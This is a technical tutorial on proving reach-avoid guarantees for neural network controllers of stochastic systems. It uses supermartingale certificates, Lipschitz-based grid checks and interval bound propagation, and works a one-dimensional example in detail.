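# Verifying neural network controllers for stochastic systems with Lipschitz-based certificates

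## Stochastic systems, reach-avoid specifications and certificates

A neural network controller takes in a machine's current state, such as its position and speed, and outputs an action, such as a motor torque. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which a training program runs the network in a simulator and adjusts its weights to raise its score. The trained controller often performs well on average, but a good average doesn't rule out rare crashes, which matter most for a car or a drone.

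Formal verification aims for a proof instead. For a system subject to random noise, the statement to prove has the form "with probability at least 0.99, the system reaches its goal before it enters an unsafe state". One way to prove it is to find a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. If the certificate satisfies a few inequalities at every state, a theorem guarantees the probability statement without simulation. In recent work the certificate is itself a neural network. Since the system has infinitely many states, a computer checks slightly stricter inequalities at finitely many of them. A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the functions involved can change, then ensures that the original inequalities hold at the states in between.

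### The system and the specification

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. At each step the system is in a state x(t), a list of real numbers belonging to a state space X. The policy π, which is another name for the controller, maps the state to an action π(x(t)). A known function f, the dynamics, then gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), ω(t)).

The last argument, ω(t), is the noise, such as a gust of wind or the mismatch between the model and the real machine. Its value at each step is drawn independently from the same known probability distribution. Once the policy and the initial state are fixed, only the noise differs between runs, so a set of runs has a well-defined probability.

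A reach-avoid specification consists of a set of initial states, a target set, an unsafe set and a probability threshold ρ. The reach-avoid probability from an initial state is the probability that the system enters the target set at some time t without having been in the unsafe set at any time up to t. The system satisfies the specification if this probability is at least ρ for every initial state. The specification sets no deadline for reaching the target and does not restrict what happens afterwards.

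*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the state space and the set of noise values are closed and bounded, and that f and π are Lipschitz continuous (defined below). The notation also implicitly assumes that f maps X into X, so the system can never leave its state space, whatever the noise value. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the assumptions that limit where such certificates apply. Gaussian noise added directly to the state violates it on any bounded X, because the noise always has a positive probability of pushing the state outside X.

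A small example will serve throughout. The state is a single number between −2 and 2, the dynamics are x′ = x + u + 0.1ω, where x′ is the next state and u the action, and ω is uniform between −1 and 1. The policy is π(x) = −0.5x, so the controlled system follows

x′ = 0.5x + 0.1ω.

Each step halves the distance to zero and then adds a disturbance of magnitude at most 0.1. Initial states have |x| ≤ 1, the target is |x| ≤ 0.4, and the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 1.8. From any state with |x| ≤ 2, the next state has |x′| ≤ 1.1, so the system stays within its state space.

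### Why simulation is not enough

The obvious way to test a policy is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose N independent runs from one initial state all succeed. If the true failure probability were p, this would happen with probability (1−p)^N, so we can rule out p at 95% confidence only if (1−p)^N is below 0.05. Ruling out p = 0.1 takes 29 runs, and ruling out p = 0.000001 takes about three million. Even then, the procedure may be wrong one time in twenty.

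Simulation has two other problems that more runs do not solve. The specification covers a continuum of initial states, but each simulation starts from only one. The specification also sets no time limit, while every simulation ends after finitely many steps. A run that has reached neither the target nor the unsafe set by then is inconclusive.

A high probability of safety at each step does not guarantee a high probability of safety over the whole run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that a thousand steps are all safe is only about 0.37. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) argue that methods that certify one action at a time by sampling are unsuitable for long or unlimited time horizons because their statistical error accumulates.

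The certificate's inequalities involve an expected value over the noise. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) compute guaranteed upper bounds on this expectation rather than estimating it from samples. Averaging over a few thousand samples would take little computation, but a sample mean comes with only a statistical bound.

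### The reach-avoid supermartingale

For systems without noise, the classical certificate is a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that falls at every step. A run that starts below some level of the function therefore never rises above it. Noise breaks this argument because it can raise the function's value at some steps. The function can still fall on average, however, and the theory of supermartingales lets us derive statements about probability from that. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares it to a player's fortune in an unfair game.

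The gambling analogy explains the safety half of the method. A player starts with one coin, cannot go into debt, and plays a game that never favours him. His chance of ever holding ten coins is at most one in ten, because otherwise he could stop on reaching ten and expect to leave with more than one. Similarly, if the value is never negative and does not rise on average, and it is at most 1 in the initial states and at least 10 in the unsafe states, the system enters the unsafe set with probability at most 0.1.

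Žikelić and colleagues built this into a definition. A continuous function V from states to real numbers is a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM, if V(x) ≥ 0 at every state and it also satisfies these conditions:

- Initial condition: V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- Safety condition: V(x) ≥ 1/(1−ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Expected decrease condition: there is a number ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target with V(x) < 1/(1−ρ).

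Here E is the expected value over the noise ω. The original definition also requires the decrease in the boundary case V(x) = 1/(1−ρ). Badings and colleagues drop this requirement, and the proof holds without it.

The decrease must be by a fixed ε because a function can fall at every step without the system ever reaching the target. For example, a noiseless system that starts at 1 and moves half of the remaining way towards 0.4 at each step never reaches the target |x| ≤ 0.4. The function |x| falls at every step, but the falls shrink towards zero. No single ε works for all of them, so |x| does not meet the definition of a certificate for this system.

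### Why a RASM proves the specification

If a RASM exists, the system satisfies the reach-avoid specification. Žikelić and colleagues proved this theorem using a convergence theorem for supermartingales and a maximal inequality. The shorter argument below is from Badings and colleagues, with one step filled in from Lechner and colleagues.

**Stopping the process.** Fix an initial state x(0) and let λ = 1/(1−ρ). Let σ be the first time t at which x(t) is in the target or V(x(t)) ≥ λ. Whether σ ≤ t depends only on the states up to time t, so σ is a stopping time. Let Y(t) equal V(x(t)) up to time σ and V(x(σ)) from then on. Before σ, the state is outside the target and has a value below λ, so the expected decrease condition applies and Y falls by at least ε on average at each step. After σ, Y does not change. The expected next value of Y is therefore never higher than its current value, so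 Y is a supermartingale, and it is never negative.

**Stopping is almost sure.** Taking expectations of the one-step inequality gives

E[Y(t+1)] ≤ E[Y(t)] − ε·P(σ > t),

because the fall of ε occurs only in runs that have not yet stopped. Adding this up over the first t steps, and using the fact that Y is never negative, gives

0 ≤ E[Y(t)] ≤ V(x(0)) − ε·(P(σ > 0) + P(σ > 1) + … + P(σ > t−1)).

The sum in brackets is therefore at most V(x(0))/ε, however large t is. As t grows, that sum tends to E[σ], the expected stopping time. So E[σ] ≤ V(x(0))/ε, and a time with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1. (The proof by Badings and colleagues reaches this bound in one line, by writing E[V(x(σ))] as E[V(x(0)) − εσ]. That line already presupposes that σ is finite, and the equality should be an inequality. The induction that Lechner and colleagues use needs neither.)

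**Optional stopping.** Since runs stop with probability 1, V(x(σ)) is well defined with probability 1, and the optional stopping theorem for nonnegative supermartingales gives E[V(x(σ))] ≤ V(x(0)). The bound E[Y(t)] ≤ V(x(0)) at every finite time t is not enough on its own to imply this bound at a random time. For example, a player who bets one coin on each toss of a fair coin, with unlimited credit, and stops once he is one coin ahead will win with probability 1, even though his expected winnings at any fixed time are zero. This strategy works only because his debts have no limit. A nonnegative process is bounded below, so the theorem follows from Fatou's lemma, a standard result on limits of nonnegative random variables.

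**Markov's inequality.** A nonnegative random quantity exceeds or equals λ with probability at most its expectation divided by λ. Applied to V(x(σ)), this gives

P(V(x(σ)) ≥ λ) ≤ E[V(x(σ))]/λ ≤ (1−ρ)·V(x(0)) ≤ 1−ρ,

where the last step is the initial condition. So with probability at least ρ the process stops at a value below λ. By the definition of σ it can then only have stopped in the target. At every time up to and including σ the value was below λ, and the safety condition places every unsafe state at λ or above. The run has thus reached the target without touching the unsafe set, which completes the proof.

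The argument gives a slightly stronger guarantee than the theorem. From an initial state x(0), the success probability is at least 1 − (1−ρ)·V(x(0)), which exceeds ρ when V(x(0)) is below 1. A cleverer argument could not get much more from the same conditions. Kushner noted that the underlying inequality can hold with equality if all we know is that V does not rise on average. For example, a value that jumps from 1 to 10 with probability 0.1, and to 0 otherwise, has an expected next value of exactly 1. A tighter guarantee requires a better V or more knowledge of the system.

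In *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, a survey of these certificates, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) point out that the avoidance half of the proof works with ε = 0. Only reaching the target needs the strict decrease. With ε = 0 and no target, a RASM becomes a stochastic barrier function, which certifies safety alone. With ε > 0 and an empty target, no RASM can exist for any ρ above zero, because the almost-sure stopping step of the proof would force the value up to λ with probability 1, while Markov's inequality allows this with probability at most 1−ρ.

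If there are unsafe states, the threshold ρ cannot be exactly 1, because 1/(1−ρ) would be undefined. In principle, it can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Cao and colleagues also analyse a certificate that uses separate functions for safety and reaching the target. The first is a barrier function h₁, which is at most 1−ρ on the initial states and at least 1 outside the safe set, and whose expected value never rises anywhere in the safe set. The second is a nonnegative function h₂, whose expected value falls by ε at each step until the system reaches the target. Together they prove the reach-avoid specification. But because the condition on h₁ also applies inside the target, h₁ bounds the probability that the system ever leaves the safe set, even after reaching the target, which is more than the specification requires. If a system is bound to leave the safe set eventually, no useful h₁ exists,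 even if most runs reach the target first. A RASM places no expected decrease requirement on states in the target, which is an advantage for tasks that end on arrival.

### Ranking supermartingales and the time to the target

If there is no unsafe set, a simpler certificate is enough. A ranking supermartingale is a continuous, nonnegative function V whose expected value falls by at least some ε > 0 per step from every state outside the target. The almost-sure stopping step alone then proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1. A ranking supermartingale gives no quantitative safety guarantee, because it has no levels to compare.

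Lechner and colleagues used these functions to prove stability. Their target is a region that the system cannot leave once it is inside, so reaching it amounts to settling there for good. They preferred ranking supermartingales to the older stochastic Lyapunov functions partly because the latter must equal zero on the whole target region, which is an awkward condition to train a neural network to meet exactly. The other reason was time. If T is the first time in the target, then

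E[T] ≤ V(x(0))/ε,

and by Markov's inequality the probability that T is at least t is at most V(x(0))/(εt).

That tail falls off slowly, so one has to wait ten times as long to make the probability of lateness ten times smaller. For systems with bounded steps, they also give a bound that shrinks exponentially in t, A·exp(−tε²/(2(c+ε)²)) with A = exp(ε·V(x(0))/(c+ε)²). Their theorem describes c as a limit on how far the state moves in one step, but it relies on Azuma's inequality, which requires c to limit the change in V. A limit on the movement of the state must therefore first be multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of V. Otherwise one could improve the bound at will by multiplying V by a large number.

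For a RASM, V(x(0))/ε is an upper bound on the expected value of σ, the time until either the run reaches the target or V climbs to the level 1/(1−ρ). This is not quite a bound on the expected time to reach the target, because V may reach that level first.

### Where these certificates came from

The mathematics is much older than neural network controllers. Kushner's 1960s report *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, which covers continuous-time systems, contains both the supermartingale bound on how far a run can stray and the bound V(x)/ε on the expected time to a target. In his 1974 paper, he states both in discrete time and notes that the bound on straying still holds if V is known to fall on average only at states where its value is below λ. The RASM's expected decrease condition has the same restriction. The soundness of a RASM is in this sense a combination of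 two of Kushner's results, with λ set to 1/(1−ρ).

Kushner had no way to find V for a given system. Prajna and co-authors made progress on this with barrier certificates. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) uses a barrier certificate to derive an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set, and computes the certificate by convex optimisation for systems described by polynomials. A later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, treats random noise and worst-case disturbances in one framework.

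Ranking supermartingales came from program analysis. *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) used them to prove that programs that make random choices terminate with probability 1. Proving that a program halts is mathematically the same problem as proving that a system reaches a target, and in 2021 Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger applied the idea to control, with a neural network as the certificate. A year later they added the safety levels to create the RASM. The main advance over Kushner is practical, since a neural V can be fitted to systems that are not polynomial, provided that it can then be checked.

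### Lipschitz constants

Checking V is where Lipschitz constants enter. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L such that

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖₁

for all inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖₁ is the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. For a function of one variable made of straight pieces, L is the steepest slope, up or down. The choice of norm affects the number: the function x₁ + x₂ has Lipschitz constant 1 in the 1-norm, but 2 if the largest coordinate difference measures the distance between inputs.

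A function that has such an L is Lipschitz continuous. Neural networks with the usual activation functions have this property, so Žikelić and colleagues are right that their networks have it. However, they infer it from the networks being continuous on a closed and bounded set, which is not enough in general. The square root is continuous on [0, 1], but it is not Lipschitz continuous there because its slope grows without limit near zero.

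Finding the smallest L, the Lipschitz constant, exactly is computationally intractable for a neural network of realistic size, as Badings and colleagues stress. Verifiers therefore use a Lipschitz bound, which is any computed number guaranteed to be at least the Lipschitz constant. Much of the literature calls both the "Lipschitz constant", which obscures the gap between them.

### A certificate for the running example

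For the one-dimensional system above, a RASM can be written down by hand. Let

V(x) = |x| + (s−1)·max(|x|−1, 0), with s = (1/(1−ρ) − 1)/0.8.

For ρ = 0.9 this gives s = 9/0.8 = 11.25. The graph is a V shape whose arms have slope 1 out to |x| = 1 and slope 11.25 beyond. A small neural network with four ReLU units can compute this function, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) and the other term splits in the same way.

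V is continuous and nonnegative. The initial states satisfy |x| ≤ 1, so V(x) = |x| ≤ 1 there and the initial condition holds. The slope s = 11.25 was chosen so that at |x| = 1.8, V(x) = 1 + 0.8·11.25 = 10, which is exactly 1/(1−ρ). V increases with |x| beyond that point, so the safety condition also holds.

That leaves the expected decrease condition, which applies where 0.4 < |x| < 1.8. From such a state the next one satisfies |x′| ≤ 0.5·1.8 + 0.1 = 1, so it lands on the shallow part of the graph, where V(x′) = |x′|. The noise is too weak to carry the state across zero, because 0.5|x| is above 0.2 and the nudge is at most 0.1. Its average effect is therefore nil, and

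E[V(x′)] = 0.5|x|.

Since V(x) is at least |x|, the expected fall is at least 0.5|x|, which is more than 0.2. The condition therefore holds with ε = 0.2, and V is a RASM for ρ = 0.9. For larger |x|, the expected fall is much larger than required. At |x| = 1.5, V drops from 6.625 to an expected 0.75.

The true success probability is higher than 0.9. From |x| ≤ 1, the next state has |x| ≤ 0.6 and the one after that has |x| ≤ 0.4, so every run reaches the target within two steps, whatever the noise, and never goes beyond |x| = 1. The reach-avoid probability is therefore exactly 1. From x = 1, the bound V(x(0))/ε on the expected number of steps is five.

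The Lipschitz constants are 0.5 for the policy, 1 for the dynamics f (as a function of state, action and noise together), and s = 11.25 for V. The system is about as safe as possible and a valid certificate is known, so any difficulty in verifying that certificate comes from the checking method rather than the system.

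## How checking finitely many points covers every state

The verifier, the program that checks a certificate, divides the state space into small cells and evaluates the certificate's expected next value at the centre of each one. It requires a larger decrease there than the definition of a RASM does. If the extra decrease is at least as large as the most the decrease can change between the centre and any other point in the cell, the original condition holds throughout the cell. Lipschitz bounds determine how large the extra decrease must be.

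### From the centre of a cell to its edge

In a d-dimensional state space, Badings and colleagues define the cell with centre x̃ and mesh size τ as the set of states whose coordinates each differ from those of x̃ by at most τ/d. These d differences sum to at most τ, so every state in the cell is within a 1-norm distance τ of the centre.

Let L_π and L_V be Lipschitz bounds on the policy and the certificate. For the dynamics f, L_fx limits how far the next state moves when only the current state changes, and L_fu limits how far it moves when only the action changes. Let x be any state in the cell, and suppose x and x̃ both move one step under the same noise value ω.

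1. The two actions differ by at most L_π·τ.
2. Changing the state from x̃ to x while keeping the action moves the next state by at most L_fx·τ. Changing the action as well moves it by at most a further L_fu·L_π·τ. By the triangle inequality, the two next states differ by at most (L_fx + L_fu·L_π)·τ.
3. The certificate's values at the two next states therefore differ by at most K·τ, where

K = L_V·(L_fx + L_fu·L_π).

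This holds for every value of ω, so it also holds on average:

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] + τK.

Comparing the two states under the same noise is valid because the distribution of ω does not depend on the state. The comparison is also valid for a system whose disturbances grow with its speed, provided that f includes this growth and L_fx accounts for it.

Let V_LB(x̃) be a number that V does not go below anywhere in the cell. Suppose the verifier has established at the centre that

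E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V_LB(x̃) − τK.

Adding τK to both sides and using the previous inequality shows that the expected next value from x is below V_LB(x̃), which is at most V(x). So the expected value of the certificate decreases from every state in the cell. A RASM also needs a single ε that works everywhere. Each cell passes the test with a positive margin, and since there are finitely many cells, the smallest margin is also positive and can serve as ε.

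Lechner and colleagues used an older, looser test that compares the expected next value with V(x̃) − τK′, where K′ = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1) and L_f is a single Lipschitz bound for the dynamics. The last "+ 1" in K′ is there because V can be lower at x than at x̃ by up to L_V·τ. The newer test accounts for this with V_LB(x̃), which is usually more accurate. Splitting L_f into separate bounds for the state (L_fx) and the control input (L_fu) can matter more. In one collision-avoidance benchmark, Badings and colleagues give L_fx = 3 and L_fu = 0.2, and their bounds on L_π for the trained policies average about 6. The split bounds then reduce the factor L_f·(L_π + 1) from about 21, with a single L_f of 3, to about 4.2.

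### The conditions that the verifier checks

Badings and colleagues call a nonnegative, Lipschitz continuous function V a discrete RASM if it passes three tests on a set of cells that covers the state space. V_UB(x̃) is an upper bound on V in the cell containing x̃.

- Initial condition: V_UB(x̃) ≤ 1 for every cell that contains an initial state.
- Safety condition: V_LB(x̃) ≥ 1/(1−ρ) for every cell that contains an unsafe state.
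- Expected decrease condition: E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V_LB(x̃) − τK for every cell that contains a state outside the target and has V_LB(x̃) < 1/(1−ρ).

Every discrete RASM is a RASM. The argument above proves this for the third condition, because any state where the original condition applies lies in a cell that the third test covers. The first two conditions follow from the definitions of V_UB and V_LB and do not involve K. The mesh size can differ from cell to cell, so a verifier can use small cells only where they are needed.

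A valid RASM can still fail the tests when the cells are too large. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, describes the same limitation for noiseless systems in continuous time, where the certificate proves that neighbouring trajectories draw together. His grid test is sound, so passing it proves the certificate valid, but it is not complete, because a valid certificate can fail if its slack is smaller than the margin the grid requires. For a RASM, smaller cells eventually help. If the expected decrease at a cell's centre is at least ε, and the verifier computes the expectation and the cell's minimum exactly, the cell passes once τ is below ε/(K + L_V).

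### Bounding the certificate on a cell

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes V_LB and V_UB by running the network on intervals instead of numbers, starting with the cell's interval for each input. Multiplying by a positive weight scales both ends of an interval, and multiplying by a negative weight also swaps them. The program adds up the lower ends and the upper ends separately, adds the bias to each sum, and applies the activation function to both results, which is valid because the usual activation functions never decrease. After the last layer, the final interval contains V(x) for every x in the cell.

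The certificate of the running example is a network with four ReLU units:

V(x) = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) + 10.25·max(x−1, 0) + 10.25·max(−x−1, 0).

On the cell from 0.4 to 0.5, the first unit has the interval [0.4, 0.5] and the other three are zero, so IBP gives the exact range of V. On the cell from −0.1 to 0.1, the first two units each have the interval [0, 0.1], and IBP adds them to get [0, 0.2]. The true maximum is only 0.1, because both units depend on the same x and cannot both be large at once, but IBP treats them as independent. The overestimate is larger for deeper networks and shrinks as the cell gets smaller.

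Badings and colleagues report that IBP bounds on V are generally tighter than those from Lipschitz constants. On the cell from 0.4 to 0.5, with L_V = 11.25, the Lipschitz lower bound is V(0.45) − 11.25 × 0.05, or about −0.11, which is useless because V is never negative. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.4 on the same cell.

### Bounding the expected value

The other side of the expected decrease condition contains the average of a neural network's output over random noise, and in general there is no formula for it. An upper bound is enough. The verifier splits the set of noise values into cells C₁, …, C_k and assumes the worst within each one:

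E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] ≤ Σᵢ P(ω ∈ Cᵢ) · sup{V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)) : ω ∈ Cᵢ}.

IBP bounds each supremum. The noise cell produces a box of possible next states, and the program pushes that box through V.

In the running example, the next state from x̃ = 1 is 0.5 + 0.1ω, and the exact expectation of V there is 0.5. Dividing the noise into twelve equal cells gives an upper bound of 0.508. A single cell gives 0.6, which is equivalent to requiring V to fall even under the worst possible noise. The excess over the exact expectation is inversely proportional to the number of cells. Badings and colleagues use twelve intervals per noise coordinate in most two-dimensional benchmarks, which makes 144 noise cells. For collision avoidance, where the noise is stronger, they use 24 per coordinate.

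Lechner and colleagues tested how tight such bounds are on an inverted pendulum with a trained certificate. At 100 random states, they compared the bound with the average over 1,000 simulated next states. The bound was already tight with a modest number of cells and converged to the average as the cells became smaller.

Averaging V over simulated next states gives only a statistical bound, and the average can be badly wrong. Rare noise values can dominate the expectation when V has a wide range, as it must for a high threshold. Suppose one noise value in 10,000 sends the system to a state where V is 100,000. This adds 10 to the expected value, but a sample of 1,000 misses it with probability about 0.9, and the sample average then looks safe. A confidence bound could allow for this, but it would have to hold at every cell at once. Sampling is good enough for training, where a bad estimate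 only wastes time. Badings and colleagues use 16 noise samples per state in training.

Finitely many bounded cells cannot cover unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise. Lechner and colleagues deal with this by a change of variable called the probability integral transform. If F is the cumulative distribution function of one noise coordinate, one can draw z uniformly between 0 and 1 and set ω = F⁻¹(z). The function F⁻¹ becomes part of the dynamics, and the new noise z lies in a unit cube. They assume that the noise coordinates are independent, so each can have its own transform. (Their formula weights every cell by the largest cell volume instead of its probability. For equal cells in the unit cube the two are the same, but for other noise the correct weight is the probability.)

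The transform makes the noise space bounded but keeps the tail of the distribution. The cell of z-values next to 1 still corresponds to arbitrarily large values of ω, so the supremum of V over that cell is finite only if V is bounded on the next states. One remedy is to cap V at 1/(1−ρ), which Badings and colleagues note is possible for any RASM. A tail cell with probability p then adds at most p/(1−ρ) to the bound. For p = 0.001, this is 0.01 if ρ = 0.9 but 1,000 if ρ = 0.999999, so high thresholds need tail cells with far smaller probabilities.

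### The running example needs 122 cells

The running example has L_fx = 1, L_fu = 1, L_π = 0.5 and, for ρ = 0.9, L_V = 11.25. Therefore

K = 11.25 × (1 + 1 × 0.5) = 16.875.

The initial and safety conditions hold with no slack, because V is exactly 1 at |x| = 1 and exactly 10 at |x| = 1.8. A cell that touches x = 1 from outside contains an initial state, but V is above 1 in the rest of the cell, so the cell fails the initial condition. For this certificate, the solution is to fill the initial and unsafe sets exactly with separate cells. A trained certificate needs some slack at these boundaries.

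The expected decrease condition applies where 0.4 < |x| < 1.8. Place the cells so that one begins exactly at the edge of the target, and suppose that the verifier computes cell minima and expectations exactly. The cell next to the target runs from 0.4 to 0.4 + 2τ. Its centre is 0.4 + τ, the expected next value from there is 0.2 + 0.5τ, and the minimum of V in the cell is 0.4. The condition is

0.2 + 0.5τ < 0.4 − 16.875τ,

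which requires τ to be below 0.2/17.375, or about 0.0115. Cells further out have more room, so this one sets the limit. Each side of the state space has a stretch of length 1.4 to cover with cells of width 2τ, which takes 61 cells. The two sides together take 122. With twelve noise cells instead of exact expectations, the total rises to 128.

In the region that matters, the next state is 0.5x + 0.1ω and stays within |x| ≤ 1, where V has slope 1. The true slope of the value after one step is therefore 0.5, not 16.875. With K = 0.5, the condition for the first cell becomes τ < 0.2, and 8 cells are enough.

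The ratio between the two values of K is 33.75, which is 3 × 11.25. The factor of 3 comes from adding L_fx and L_fu·L_π. If x rises by 1, the first term of the dynamics raises the next state by 1 and the policy lowers it by 0.5, so the net change is 0.5, but the triangle inequality ignores the signs and gives 1.5. This overestimate is worst for controllers that work well. For example, the policy π(x) = −x cancels the state completely, so the next state is pure noise and the true slope is 0, but the bound gives 1 + 1 = 2.

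The factor of 11.25 comes from using one Lipschitz bound for the whole of V. The certificate is steep only for |x| above 1, and no next state from the checked region lands there. A global L_V includes the steep part anyway. Removing each loss separately shows what it costs:

| Bound on the change in V after one step | K | τ must be below | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older test with K′ | 28.125 | 0.0072 | 194 |
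| L_V·(L_fx + L_fu·L_π) | 16.875 | 0.0115 | 122 |
| L_V and the true slope of the next state | 5.625 | 0.033 | 44 |
| True slope of V where next states land, and L_fx + L_fu·L_π | 1.5 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Both true slopes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 |

In more than one dimension, K is also loose because it is a single number for all directions. It must be at least as large as the slope along the steepest coordinate, and the proof multiplies it by the full distance τ. But a cell extends only τ/d along each coordinate, so the change is at most τ times the average of the coordinates' slopes. Preciado derives a similar coordinatewise bound for his own test. On three certificates, this bound reduced the required margin by 2% to 11%, which is small compared with the factors in the table.

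If the cells are barely small enough for the check to pass, the resulting ε is also much smaller than it could be. With 122 cells, the smallest margin is about 0.0006, although V actually falls by at least 0.2. The reach-avoid guarantee does not depend on the size of ε, but the bound V(x(0))/ε on the expected number of steps does. Starting from x = 1, the bound is about 1,600 steps with this margin, compared with 5 steps for ε = 0.2.

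### What the proof assumes about the system

The argument is a proof only if the Lipschitz bounds are valid, the dynamics keep the state inside the state space, the noise cells cover the noise, and the state cells leave no gaps. The three tests do not check any of these conditions.

Programs compute L_π and L_V from the networks' weights, as the next section explains. Someone usually works out the bounds for the dynamics by hand, and mistakes are easy to make. Badings and colleagues list L_fu = 0.5 for a four-dimensional drone model they used in preliminary experiments. In the dynamics as printed, raising the first action by 1 changes one coordinate of the next state by 0.125 and another by 0.5, so L_fu must be at least 0.625 in the 1-norm. If the verifier used 0.5, the proof does not cover the certificates it accepted for this model, although they may well be valid.

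The second assumption can fail in their linear benchmark, where both coordinates of the state lie between −1.5 and 1.5. From the corner (1.5, 1.5), the action 1 leads to about (2.02, 1.85) before noise. A sensible policy would not choose this action there, but this has to be proved. Once a run leaves the state space, it is at a state where V has not been checked, so the supermartingale argument no longer applies.

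A safe fix is to count leaving the state space as failure. If V is at least 1/(1−ρ) on the whole boundary of a box-shaped state space, the verifier can cap V at that level and assign the same value everywhere outside. The capped function is still continuous, its Lipschitz constant is no larger, and the proof then holds with the outside added to the unsafe set. This makes the specification stricter. In the linear benchmark, the unsafe set includes only part of the boundary, so a policy could satisfy the original specification but not the stricter one.

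Gaps between cells can arise from a mistake about norms. A square with half-width τ has corners at a 1-norm distance of 2τ from its centre, so a program that doesn't divide by the dimension d covers only part of each square with a valid bound. Gaps can also arise when the computer rounds the positions of the grid points. Preciado's verifier guards against this by measuring the largest spacing between adjacent grid points as stored and using it instead of the intended spacing.

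Even when all these assumptions hold, the theorem applies only to the model f and the stated noise distribution. A later section covers what happens when these are wrong.

### Rounding errors

The proofs by Lechner and colleagues and by Badings and colleagues treat all arithmetic as exact, but their verifiers run in JAX, a Python library that computes in floating point, rounding each number to a limited number of digits. For ρ = 0.999999, a RASM has to reach 1,000,000. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1,000,000 are about 0.06 apart, so rounding can hide a decrease smaller than that.

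Rounding can make a Lipschitz-based check unreliable, as research on image classifiers shows. Certifiers for these classifiers use a Lipschitz bound to prove that no change to an image below a given size alters its label. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that, for a network with tiny weights, rounding made an existing certifier by Leino and co-authors compute Lipschitz bounds of 0. It then certified every output against changes of any size. A RASM verifier with the same fault would compute K = 0 and in effect check only the centres of the cells.

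Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs about programs, and used exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. For the same network, the certifier computed a bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹² and correctly did not certify the output.

Some algorithms also underestimate a Lipschitz bound when stopped early, which invalidates the proof. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that the power method, a common way to estimate how much a matrix can stretch a vector in the Euclidean norm, converges from below. Gram iteration, an alternative, converges from above. RASM verifiers that use the 1-norm avoid this problem because the corresponding matrix norm is the largest column sum of absolute values.

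Exact fractions are slow for large networks. Preciado's verifier mostly uses ordinary floating-point numbers but rounds every interval outward, so that the true value always lies inside. It also fails closed, treating any doubtful result as a failure. Ordinary arithmetic can reject a certificate, but acceptance requires the outward-rounded bound to pass at every grid point, and any overflow or invalid operation causes rejection. In his experiments with neural certificates, a check took a median of 11 seconds for about 64 million evaluations, so careful arithmetic is practical at that scale. A RASM verifier could do the same by rounding K, the IBP bounds and the sum over noise cells, each in whichever direction makes the test harder to pass.

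Even an exact verifier would leave one gap, because the deployed network also rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the verified certifier issued false certificates for this reason. A network that rounds is not Lipschitz continuous, since two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still give outputs that differ by a fixed rounding step. For three normally trained classifiers, the failures had little practical importance because they occurred for image changes of around a millionth or less, and a search at the usual sizes of change found none among certified test images. But when Murray added very large biases that cancel out in exact arithmetic, the search refuted the certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified images of handwritten digits and 7.9% of the certified images in a harder data set. The certifier could not detect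 these failures because its Lipschitz bounds do not depend on the biases.

Murray keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the output. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program he ran is unverified Python. The same approach works for RASMs, where only the policy needs the rounding bound because the certificate never runs on the machine. If rounding changes the action by at most e at every state, it raises the expected next value of V by at most L_V·L_fu·e. In the running example with 122 cells, the margin of 0.0006 allows e up to about 0.00005. That is several hundred times the rounding error of a single 32-bit operation on numbers near 1, but it leaves less room for a policy network that adds up thousands of terms.

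## Computing Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

The constant K in the expected decrease condition includes Lipschitz bounds for two neural networks, the policy (L_π) and the certificate (L_V). In the running example, both bounds can be read off the graphs. The networks that Badings and colleagues verify have three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, so the verifier needs an algorithm to compute the bounds. If the algorithm overestimates either Lipschitz constant, K is larger than necessary.

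### The product of layer norms

A feed-forward network with weight matrices A₁, …, A_n computes h_ℓ = R(A_ℓ·h_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ) at each layer ℓ. Here h₀ is the input, b_ℓ is a bias vector, and R applies an activation function such as ReLU to each coordinate. The last layer often has no activation function.

Consider two different inputs and follow the distance between them through the network. Multiplying by A_ℓ stretches the distance by at most the matrix norm ‖A_ℓ‖, which for the 1-norm is the largest column sum of absolute values. Adding the biases shifts both points equally. An activation function whose slope is never steeper than 1 cannot increase the distance. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore at most

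‖A_n‖ · … · ‖A₂‖ · ‖A₁‖.

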